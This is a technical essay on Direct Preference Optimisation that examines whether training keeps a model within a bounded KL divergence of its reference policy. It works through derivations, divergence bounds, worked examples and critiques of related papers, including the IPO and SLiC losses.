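# Does Direct Preference Optimisation keep a model close to its reference model, and can that be proved?

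## What DPO trains, and what it means to stay close to the reference model

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well on that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. DPO replaces both stages with one round of training on a fixed dataset. It is still widely used. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition November 2026) recommends that most practitioners start with methods of this kind,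 even though reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in comparisons.

RLHF includes the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because a language model trained only to maximise reward may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalised objective, but the resulting loss has no penalty term, so it is not obvious whether a model trained with DPO has the same protection.

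### Policies, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model, which researchers call a policy, assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A response is made of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long responses therefore have tiny probabilities. For example, a response of twenty tokens, each with probability 1/10, has probability 10⁻²⁰.

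The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which fine-tuning starts, usually one already trained on example answers. DPO trains one copy of this model and keeps another frozen for comparison. The two copies are identical when training begins.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l. In the original method, π_ref generates both responses and a person picks the better one. Practice often differs. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models of 2025, took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from a model in the same family about fifty times smaller, so neither response came from the model being trained. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated this kind of mismatch, and when the model that generated the data is unavailable, they first train π_ref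 on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how the labels arise. In the Bradley–Terry model, every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards.

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses an equivalent form, in which each response has a "strength" of e^r and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. The assumption rules out circular preferences, where people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, as Song, Swamy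 and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*. It also leaves the absolute level of reward undetermined, a property DPO depends on. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no difference between rewards, and so changes no prediction, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

### Two directions of divergence

The standard measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is an average of log-ratios, where the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) measures how much more or less likely training has made a response y to a prompt x. The average can differ greatly depending on which policy the responses are sampled from.

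Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π

Forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = the average of log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) over responses from π_ref

Both quantities are measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. They are zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise, but they can differ greatly from each other. The example below compares two ways of changing the reference policy for a prompt with only three possible responses (probabilities are rounded).

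| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that adopts C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Policy that drops B | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.7 | 22.3 |

Half the responses from the policy that adopts C are ones the reference policy would almost never give. Reverse KL averages over the new policy's responses, so C dominates it. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, which are almost all A or B, so it measures little more than the halving of their probabilities. If the reference probability of C were zero, reverse KL would be infinite and forward KL would still be 0.7. RLHF penalises reverse KL, which suits the penalty's purpose of discouraging text that the reference model would almost never produce.

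Reverse KL is awkward to measure, though. Developers have to estimate it from samples because nobody can sum over all possible responses, and Song and colleagues stress that these samples must be on-policy, meaning drawn from the current version of the policy being trained. Estimating forward KL requires only responses from the reference policy, which a developer can collect once and reuse.

In principle, one could reuse the old responses and reweight each by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the example, however, C appears only once in 10²⁰ draws from the reference policy. Until it appears, the reweighted estimate for the policy that adopts C is −0.35 nats, although a divergence cannot be negative. Training against reverse KL also requires responses from the trained policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that the gradient of reverse KL is an average over those responses.

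(The vocabulary is not uniform. Lambert applies "forward" and "reverse" to divergence from an ideal target policy instead of the reference policy, which is a different quantity.)

### The RLHF objective and its ideal optimum

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises average reward minus a charge for divergence:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses from π, and β, a positive number, is the price of one nat. The best policy has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge:

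J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Next, take out a factor of −β and write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β·E[ log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that π_ref·exp(r/β) does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and define

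π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Since log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, it moves outside the average, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. This result is much older than DPO. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it in this compact form, which also shows that any other policy scores lower than π* by β times its KL divergence from π*.

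The ideal optimum is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 1, which means that people prefer the better one 73% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum also favours the better one 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues (they used 0.5 for summarisation), the odds become e¹⁰ to one, or about 22,000 to one. The optimum can therefore move a good deal from the reference policy even though the objective penalises movement, but its divergence is bounded if the range of rewards is bounded.

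If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does π*, whatever the reward. Zhao points out that neural language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero and instead assign extremely small values. Zhao therefore treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can use the formula for π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The idea behind DPO is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

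r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable term cancels:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Now put the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), in the place of π*, and choose θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

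−log σ( β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

and the DPO loss is the average of this over the dataset. The quantity β times the log-ratio is the implicit reward of a response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution costs no generality. If π_ref gives every response some probability, then every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one policy.

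At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by only 0.14, so the predicted preference rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. To fit a true preference rate of 73%, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 10 nats, which is the same factor of 22,000 as before.

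Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step for a pair depends on β and on a weight, the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit rewards. The weight is one half at the start, close to zero when the model orders the pair correctly by a wide margin, and close to one when it gets the pair badly wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

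Two other features of the gradient also matter for closeness. First, the probabilities under π_ref are constants that appear only in the weight, so the reference policy affects only how strongly each pair counts. Second, no step uses responses that the model itself has generated. In RLHF, the optimiser, typically an algorithm called PPO, samples responses from the model throughout training and applies the penalty to them.

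### What "close" could mean

The claim that DPO keeps a model close to its reference bundles together several claims that can come apart.

The KL term in the objective above is a penalty, not a constraint, though the literature uses the words loosely and Rafailov and colleagues themselves speak of a KL constraint. A constraint would forbid the divergence from exceeding some limit ε, whatever the reward, as in the version of RLHF in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves, for a similar KL term, that each limit tight enough to matter has a penalty coefficient with the same maximiser, but that coefficient depends on the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β has to rise tenfold to leave the optimum where it was, so β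 alone does not determine how far the optimum is from the reference model.

RLHF engineers can get around this by monitoring the divergence during training and adjusting β to hold it near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as a frequent practice. In DPO, the developer fixes β in advance, and the algorithm doesn't measure reverse KL, so it has no such measurement to prompt a correction. Lambert describes the divergence under DPO as "static" and explicitly set by β. Taken literally, that can be true only of the ideal optimum, and only once the rewards are settled.

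Then there is the matter of which policy the claim concerns. Three candidates are easy to confuse.

- The ideal optimum is π*, computed from people's true rewards. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contains a proof that π* also minimises the DPO loss when the data are unlimited, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) one that, over a finite set of responses, the loss with unlimited data has a single minimiser.
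- The loss minimiser is the policy with the lowest loss on the dataset that a developer actually has. That dataset covers a minute fraction of possible responses. The search also runs only over policies that the network can represent, what *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) calls a policy class. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) draws out a consequence: when no policy in the class fits the true rewards, the minimiser is a compromise that weights each pair by how often it occurs, so a different mix of pairs yields a different policy even if nobody's preferences have changed.
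- The trained model is whatever the optimiser has reached when the developer stops it. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one in a million, with 64 pairs per step. A short run may end far from any minimiser, and it may end close to the reference policy for reasons that have little to do with β.

A theorem about the ideal optimum applies to the trained model only to the extent that we can control the gaps between the two. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) divides those gaps into estimation error (too little data), approximation error (too limited a network) and optimisation error (training that has not found the minimum). More data eliminates the total error only if the estimator, the network and the training meet suitable conditions.

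Claims that a policy stays close to the reference model vary in strength. The claim that the divergence is finite is very weak, because it holds for any two networks that give every token some probability and stop at a maximum length. A bound by a known number is stronger, since a developer could compute it before training, but the number may be too large to be useful. A guarantee of "less than 1,000 nats" would exclude almost nothing that anyone worries about. By comparison, Rafailov and colleagues set their RLHF runs in one experiment to target divergences between 3 and 12 nats, and the policy that adopts C in the table above, at 22.3 nats, gives a response that is nearly impossible under the reference model half the time. People usually mean that the divergence is small, which is the hardest claim to prove.

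Researchers give three answers to the question. The first is yes, because DPO is derived from an objective that penalises divergence from the reference model. *P²-DPO* (2026), on hallucination in models that process images, starts from the premise that DPO "ensures the trained policy remains close to the reference policy". The second is no, because the loss involves only the responses in the dataset and does not include the divergence. Song and colleagues prove that the divergence can then be infinite. The third is that the divergence is bounded under sufficiently strong assumptions about the size of the rewards, the accuracy of the fit, and coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained policy might produce.

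## The case for yes: the policy DPO aims at is provably close

The ideal optimum π* reweights the reference policy's responses by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If no two responses to a prompt differ in reward by more than R, these weights differ by at most a factor of exp(R/β), which limits how far π* can be from the reference policy. The case for yes combines this limit with a theorem that π* also minimises the DPO loss. Both results are correct, but real training may not meet the theorem's premises.

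### How far the ideal optimum can move

The simplest proof compares two scores. No policy scores higher than π* on the RLHF objective, and that includes the reference policy. Since the reference policy has zero divergence from itself, its score is just its average reward. Therefore

E*[r] − β·KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

where E* and E_ref are averages over responses from π* and from π_ref. Rearranging gives

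KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (E*[r] − E_ref[r])/β ≤ R/β

The last step holds because two averages of the reward can differ by at most the reward range R. Each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β, so a divergence above R/β would lower it by more than any gain in reward could raise it. The bound holds for every prompt, regardless of the length or number of possible responses.

This proof throws something away. Since J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*), the reference policy falls short of the best score by exactly β·KL(π_ref‖π*). Keeping that term turns the inequality into an equation:

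KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) = (E*[r] − E_ref[r])/β

So R/β limits the sum of reverse KL and forward KL. Adopting responses that the reference policy almost never gives and dropping ones that it often gives both count toward this limit.

Each response also has its own limit. Under π*, the log-ratio of a response is r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so log Z(x) lies between the smallest and largest values of r/β. The log-ratio of every response therefore lies between −R/β and R/β. This is stronger than a limit on an average because it covers rare responses too. Suppose R = 1 and the reference policy gives a dangerous kind of response once in a million times. At β = 0.5, π* gives it at most about 7 times in a million. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times in a million, or 2.2%.

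When β is large compared with R, a different bound is sharper:

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²)

The proof gradually increases the weight t on the reward. Let π_t be the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r), so that π_t is the reference policy at t = 0 and π* at t = 1/β. The derivative of KL(π_t‖π_ref) with respect to t is t times the variance of the reward under π_t. Because the reward lies in an interval of length R, its variance is at most R²/4, which it reaches when it takes each endpoint value half the time. The derivative is therefore at most t·R²/4, and integrating from 0 to 1/β gives KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R²/(8β²).

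*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014), which predates DPO, derives the same kind of bound for a control problem, using an inequality due to Hoeffding. A looser bound is easier to prove. By a standard inequality quoted in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), the average of a quantity with range R differs between two policies by at most R·√(KL/2). Substituting this for the reward gain in the first proof gives a bound of R²/(2β²), four times the original.

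Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are e² and 1, so π* gives the better response a probability of 0.881 and the worse one 0.119. Reverse KL is 0.881·log(0.881/0.5) + 0.119·log(0.119/0.5), or about 0.33 nats, which is below the bounds of 2 and 0.5. Forward KL is 0.43 nats. The two divergences add up to 0.76, which is the gain in expected reward, 0.381, divided by β. The table repeats the calculation for a larger and a smaller β.

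| β | π* (better, worse response) | Reverse KL (nats) | R/β | R²/(8β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0.030 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005 | 0.69 | 10 | 12.5 |

The quadratic bound is almost exact at β = 2, but at β = 0.1 it is looser than R/β. In general it is the tighter of the two only when R is below 8β. At β = 0.1, DPO's usual setting, that means R below 0.8, so that people never prefer any response to any other more than 69% of the time. Real preferences are often stronger than that, which makes R/β the bound that matters in practice. (*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports a similar numerical check for soft best-of-N, a method that draws several responses from the reference policy and picks one at random, favouring high rewards. The bound there is tight at both extremes of the method's temperature setting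 and conservative in between.)

The bound R/β is loose in the last row of the table because, when the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, reverse KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, whatever the rewards. The bound is much closer to the true value when the reference policy almost never gives the best response. Let β = 0.1 and R = 5, and suppose the reference policy gives the high-reward response with probability e⁻⁴⁵ and otherwise gives a response with zero reward. Then π* gives the high-reward response 99.3% of the time, and reverse KL is 44.7 nats against a bound of 50. A policy can therefore be "provably close" in this sense and still nearly always give a response that the reference model almost never gives.

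R is probably large, because it covers every possible response, including gibberish, and people prefer almost any sensible answer to gibberish. The version of the bound that uses the reward gain avoids this problem, because gibberish hardly affects the reference policy's average reward. If the best possible response would beat one of average reward 95% of the time, the gain is at most 2.9, and the bound at β = 0.1 is 29 nats. This guarantee is loose compared with the targets of 3 to 12 nats that Rafailov and colleagues set for RLHF.

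### Why π* minimises the DPO loss

The bounds so far are about π* and do not depend on DPO. They connect to DPO through a theorem about its population loss, meaning the average loss over unlimited data.

Take two responses to a prompt, and suppose that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. The implicit rewards of a policy predict some probability q for the same event. In unlimited data, a share p of the labels on this pair favour y₁ and the rest favour y₂, so the average loss on the pair is

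−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, π* gives q = p for every pair, because its implicit rewards differ from the true rewards only by a constant for each prompt. π* therefore minimises the loss on every pair, and so the whole loss. If the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, π* is the only minimiser. Any policy that matches every preference rate must have log-ratios equal to r/β plus a constant for that prompt, and only one constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

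Rafailov and colleagues derive π* over all policies, including those that a particular network can't represent. They add that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, DPO inherits the consistency of Bradley–Terry fitting, which means that it converges to the truth as data accumulate.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader theorem. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a general convex function, which also covers two related methods, IPO (squared error) and SLiC (hinge loss). For each such function, the policy that globally minimises the loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the reward function that globally minimises the matching reward-model loss. The proof uses the correspondence between reward functions and policies, so that searching over policies is the same as searching over rewards.

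Their theorem does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, so it gives a weaker guarantee about distance. It shows that the DPO policy is optimal for the fitted reward, and the resulting bound is the range of that reward divided by β. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited, the fitted reward is the true reward plus a constant, and its range is R. Otherwise, the range of the fitted reward could be much larger than R, or infinite.

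The policy that DPO produces is therefore within R/β nats of the reference policy if all of the following are true:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with a finite reward range. Labels that look certain break this premise, because no finite difference in reward makes a preference certain.
- The reference policy gives every response some probability.
- The data reach every response, through comparisons that link them all. The loss places no direct limit on a response that the data miss.
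- The policy class contains π*.
- The data are unlimited, so that the labels on each pair occur at their true rates.
- Training finds the global minimum of the loss.

Language models come close enough to meeting the premise about the reference policy, but nobody has unlimited data or comparisons that cover every response. Whether the conclusion holds in practice depends on how much it weakens when the premises are only approximately true.

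Tang and colleagues are particularly wary of assuming global minimisation. They examine what the loss does near the start of training, where it does contain something like a penalty on movement. Write ρ for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. When βρ is small,

−log σ(βρ) ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term pushes the policy towards the preferred response, and the squared term pulls it back towards the reference policy. If the responses in the data came from the policy being trained, the gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of reverse KL. DPO uses responses from a fixed dataset, so the two gradients can point in different directions.

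Tang and colleagues construct a small example of such disagreement. The reference policy and the data distribution are each a mixture of three bell curves on a line, and training can only slide the reference policy left or right. Both reverse KL and the squared penalty are zero when the policy has not moved, but the squared penalty also has local minima far from that point, where an optimiser could get stuck. In DPO's favour, they point out that training starts at the reference policy, and that the two penalties are highly correlated near it.

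### A recent use of the bound

Yamamoto and Kawahara (September 2026) build on this result in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They teach language models new facts by first training them on documents that contain the facts, and then using a variant of DPO to help the models recall them. They argue that the second stage changes how a model retrieves knowledge while approximately preserving what it has stored. To support this, they prove that KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most the reward gain divided by β, using the same comparison of scores as above. They then assume that stored knowledge changes at most in proportion to the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and never exceeds √(KL/2).

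This argument is weak at Yamamoto and Kawahara's settings. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so √(KL/2) is informative only when KL is below 2 nats. They use β = 0.1, so the bound on π* drops below 2 nats only if the reward gain is below 0.2. A reward difference of 0.2 corresponds to only a 55% preference. Their measurements are better evidence. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.008 during the preference stage, compared with 0.063 during the document stage. They describe this as corroboration, not proof, and half of the preference-stage training data consisted of general-purpose pairs meant to prevent forgetting.

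They also warn that the bound is for π* and that the trained model "can overshoot it when trained too long". Their experiments with ordinary DPO fit that description. On multiple-choice questions about long stories, DPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ reached 52.8% accuracy at its best checkpoint and finished at 47.0%. At a quarter of that learning rate, the figures were 56.5% and 56.3%. The preference data and β were the same in both runs, so π* was the same too, and yet the trained models were clearly different. (Accuracy is only an indirect sign of divergence, and part of the loss came from answers in a broken format.)

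### Does the theorem need a good reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the link between DPO and π*. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if π* gives the preferred response in every training pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this is a condition on the reference policy:

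log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β

When the reference policy favours the rejected response too strongly, the reward difference is too small to reverse that preference. Yang and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. If the equivalence depended on this condition, the bound would rarely apply to DPO in practice.

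However, the condition concerns which of two responses is more probable, not how far π* is from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response 1% of the time and the worse one 99% of the time, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1. Then π* gives the better response 2.7% of the time, so the condition fails, yet reverse KL is only 0.01 nats. The condition can fail simply because the penalty has kept π* close to a reference policy that favours the worse response. It can also hold when π* is far from the reference policy, as in the example above where reverse KL is 44.7 nats.

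The Bradley–Terry substitution does not need the condition either. It uses the difference between two rewards, which equals β times the change in log-odds between π_ref and π*. The preferred response has the higher reward as long as its odds against the other response are higher under π* than under π_ref. In the example with 1% and 99%, the odds of the better response rise by a factor of e, so DPO's formula gives the correct preference rate of 73%. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution is valid whether or not the condition holds, but maintain that the condition is necessary because π* does not minimise the DPO loss when it fails.

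Their proof of this claim is flawed. They take a pair for which the condition fails, shift π* slightly further towards the preferred response, and show that the loss on the pair falls. But they count only the labels that favour that response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels on the same pair favour the other response (27% of them in the example), and the shift raises the loss on those. The shift increases the total loss over both kinds of label, because π* already predicts the correct proportion of each. The algebra also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If it were valid, it would also apply to pairs that satisfy the condition, and would contradict the other half of their theorem, in which π* minimises the loss.

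The 45.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Across the pairs, the log-odds under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. With a spread that wide, which response the reference policy makes more likely may be close to random. Differences in length probably explain much of the spread, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality.

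Yang and colleagues do give a good reason to want a better reference policy or a different target. They made deliberately bad reference models by training Llama on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO from each one. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 15% to 17%. Their own method, which adds a margin to the loss, scored 24% to 28%. These results are not evidence that π* is far from the reference policy, since a target close to a bad model would also perform badly. In fact, their method relies on π* being close to π_ref, because its margin uses probabilities from π_ref in place of those from π*. They prove that the resulting error approaches zero as β grows, although at β = 0.1, with their reward limit set to 1, the error bound contains a factor above 10¹⁷.

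Their flawed proof describes a real effect. In many preference datasets, each pair appears once, with a single label. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, whether the reference policy is good or bad, so no finite gap minimises it.

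## The first case for no: preferences that look certain

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when preferences look certain, DPO leads to the same extreme policy whatever β is. They base this objection on the DPO loss having no finite minimiser for pairs with a single label.

### How certainty cancels β

Suppose that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability p. As before, write ρ for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO's predicted preference matches p when

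ρ = (1/β)·log(p/(1 − p))

Doubling β halves this gap, which is how β is supposed to keep the policy near its reference. But the logarithm grows without limit as p approaches 1. At β = 0.1, the gap is 22 nats for p = 0.9, 46 for p = 0.99 and 69 for p = 0.999. At p = 1, the difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is infinite, so the gap is infinite for every β and π* gives the rejected response zero probability. The bound of R/β on the divergence of π* still holds, but R is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit the divergence.

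The argument is more serious when applied to finite data, because DPO fits recorded labels and has no access to the true preference rate, p. Few people think that human preferences are ever perfectly certain, but they can look certain in a small sample. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference rate of 80%. If one person labels the pair, the observed rate is either 100% or 0%. If three people label it, there is still a 52% chance that they all agree.

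This explains why two papers seem to contradict each other. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) write in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that preferences are deterministic "in most cases", while Tang and colleagues write that they are "almost never deterministic". Both are good descriptions, the first of the preferences recorded in datasets and the second of the preferences people hold.

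### One pair, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. One person has labelled the pair, and β = 0.1.

| Loss | Gap ρ (nats) | Probability of rejected response | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (start) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 46.0 | 10⁻²⁰ | 22.3 | 0.69 |
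| 0.001 | 69.1 | 10⁻³⁰ | 33.8 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, each tenfold cut in the loss adds about 23 nats to the gap. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. If ten people had labelled the pair and nine had chosen the same response, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(9)/0.1, or about 22 nats, and any wider gap would raise it. At β = 1, the loss would be lowest at 2.2 nats, and the rejected response would keep a probability of 10%.

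Forward KL therefore goes to infinity, while reverse KL never exceeds log 2. More generally, if y_w is the only response that gains probability, reverse KL is at most log(1/π_ref(y_w)), which it reaches when the policy always gives y_w. For a response of 300 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37 under the reference policy, this bound is 300 nats, at least 25 times the divergences that Rafailov and colleagues targeted in RLHF. When preferences look certain, then, forward KL has no general bound, and the bound on reverse KL is often too high to be useful.

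With long responses, the limit can also be very far away. Suppose each response in the pair has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, and training adjusts the two separately. It raises one log-probability about as much as it lowers the other, so a gap of 46 nats multiplies the probability of y_w by e²³, or about 10¹⁰. The policy would still almost never give y_w, and both divergences would be close to zero. In a real network, however, a change that makes one response more likely also affects many similar ones, so one pair can move the model much further than this calculation suggests.

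### How different losses behave at wide gaps

Tang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of DPO's loss. They compare it with SLiC's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), and IPO's squared loss, which they write as (βρ − 1)². The table gives the slope of each loss with respect to βρ. Training widens the gap where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive.

| βρ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
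|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0 | +2 |
| 4.6 | −0.01 | 0 | +7.2 |

Once βρ reaches 1, the hinge loss stops widening the gap and the squared loss pulls it back. The logistic loss keeps widening it, but with a steadily weaker gradient. Tang and colleagues regard this weakening as a less strict form of regularisation, and conclude that DPO needs a larger β than the other two methods to stay equally close to the reference policy.

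### The finite target of IPO

Azar and colleagues designed IPO (Identity Preference Optimisation) to remove the infinity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's ideal optimum maximises the average log-odds of beating another response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds are unbounded, so they replace them with the probability of winning:

maximise P(a response from π beats one from μ) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here μ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data, and τ corresponds to β. This is the RLHF objective with a reward equal to a response's average win rate against μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the reward range is at most 1. The ideal optimum is therefore within 1/τ nats of the reference policy in reverse KL, however certain the preferences are, by the same argument that gave R/β.

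For any two responses, the optimum has a difference in log-ratios equal to the difference in their win rates divided by τ. The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that regressing on individual labels gives the same result on average. The regression target is 1/τ if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each pair enters the loss in both orders, once with gap ρ and target 1/τ, and once with gap −ρ and target 0. The average of the two squared errors is

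½·[(ρ − 1/τ)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, so the IPO loss for a pair is (ρ − 1/(2τ))², which is lowest when the gap ρ is 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 this target is 5 nats. In Tang and colleagues' comparison the IPO target is 1/β, so their β corresponds to 2τ. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives another interpretation, in which IPO treats every recorded winner as if it would win only σ(1/2), or 62%, of the time.

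Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contained each comparison once: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had one adjustable number per response, and they trained it for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. At every value of τ they tried, DPO converged to always giving a. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ grew. By the formula for its optimum, IPO gives a 96% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 45% of the time at τ = 1, compared with 33% under the reference policy.

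The experiment confirms where DPO training eventually leads, but not how quickly a language model would get there. With nine comparisons per step, training used each comparison about 54,000 times, whereas developers usually train a language model for only a few passes over the data.

In a second example, Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of a response with no recorded wins to zero. The dataset they print can't produce this result, because it compares only two other responses, each of which beats the other once, so the reference policy already minimises DPO's loss. The claim does hold for a response that loses every comparison in which it appears.

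Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out an odd side effect of IPO's fixed target in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, IPO puts a and c two targets apart, or 10 nats at τ = 0.1. Adding the comparison in which a beats c should strengthen the case for a, but it reduces the gap between them to 6.7 nats. IPO also controls only the gap, as Jiang and colleagues note, so it doesn't limit how much probability moves to responses outside the data.

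### Minimisers that abandon the preferred response

A wide gap doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely. A gap of 46 nats could come from log-ratios of +23 for the preferred response and −23 for the rejected one, or from −20 and −66. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has almost stopped giving the preferred response.

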